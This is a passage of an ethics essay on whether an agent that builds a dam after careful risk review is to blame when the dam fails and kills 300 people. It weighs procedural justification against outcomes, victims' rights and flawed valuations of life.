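Suppose the agent does all of this and builds the dam, which then fails and kills 300 people. One view is that the decision was still justified, because the agent could use only the information it had. If 1,000 agents built dams like this one after equally careful reviews, about 10 dams would fail and about 3,000 people would die. Judging the agents by results would mean praising 990 of them and condemning 10 for making the same decision on the same evidence. It would also mean praising most agents that built such a dam without any review, since 99 percent of their dams would hold.

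The opposite view is that a good procedure may excuse the agent but doesn't make the act right. Agrawal and Danks accept that a defensible procedure will sometimes lead to acts that aren't right. Judged by its actual results, building this dam was wrong if leaving the valley alone would have turned out better. Anyone who believes people have a right not to be killed for other people's profit will think the victims still have a complaint, however careful the arithmetic, especially if nobody asked for their consent.

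Good procedure also can't make up for bad values. An agent that prices a death at 1,000 dollars could have an excellent forecasting record, publish every assumption and list everything it left out, and it would still build the dam for any gain above 3,000 dollars. Its reviewers would have to reject the price itself, on grounds other than the agent's forecasting record.

The two views conflict less than they seem to, because one is mainly about whether to blame the agent and the other is about what happened to the victims. A regulator could decide not to punish the agent and still make it compensate the families. The regulator should also have the other 999 dams inspected, since the failure is evidence that the 1 percent estimate may have been too low.
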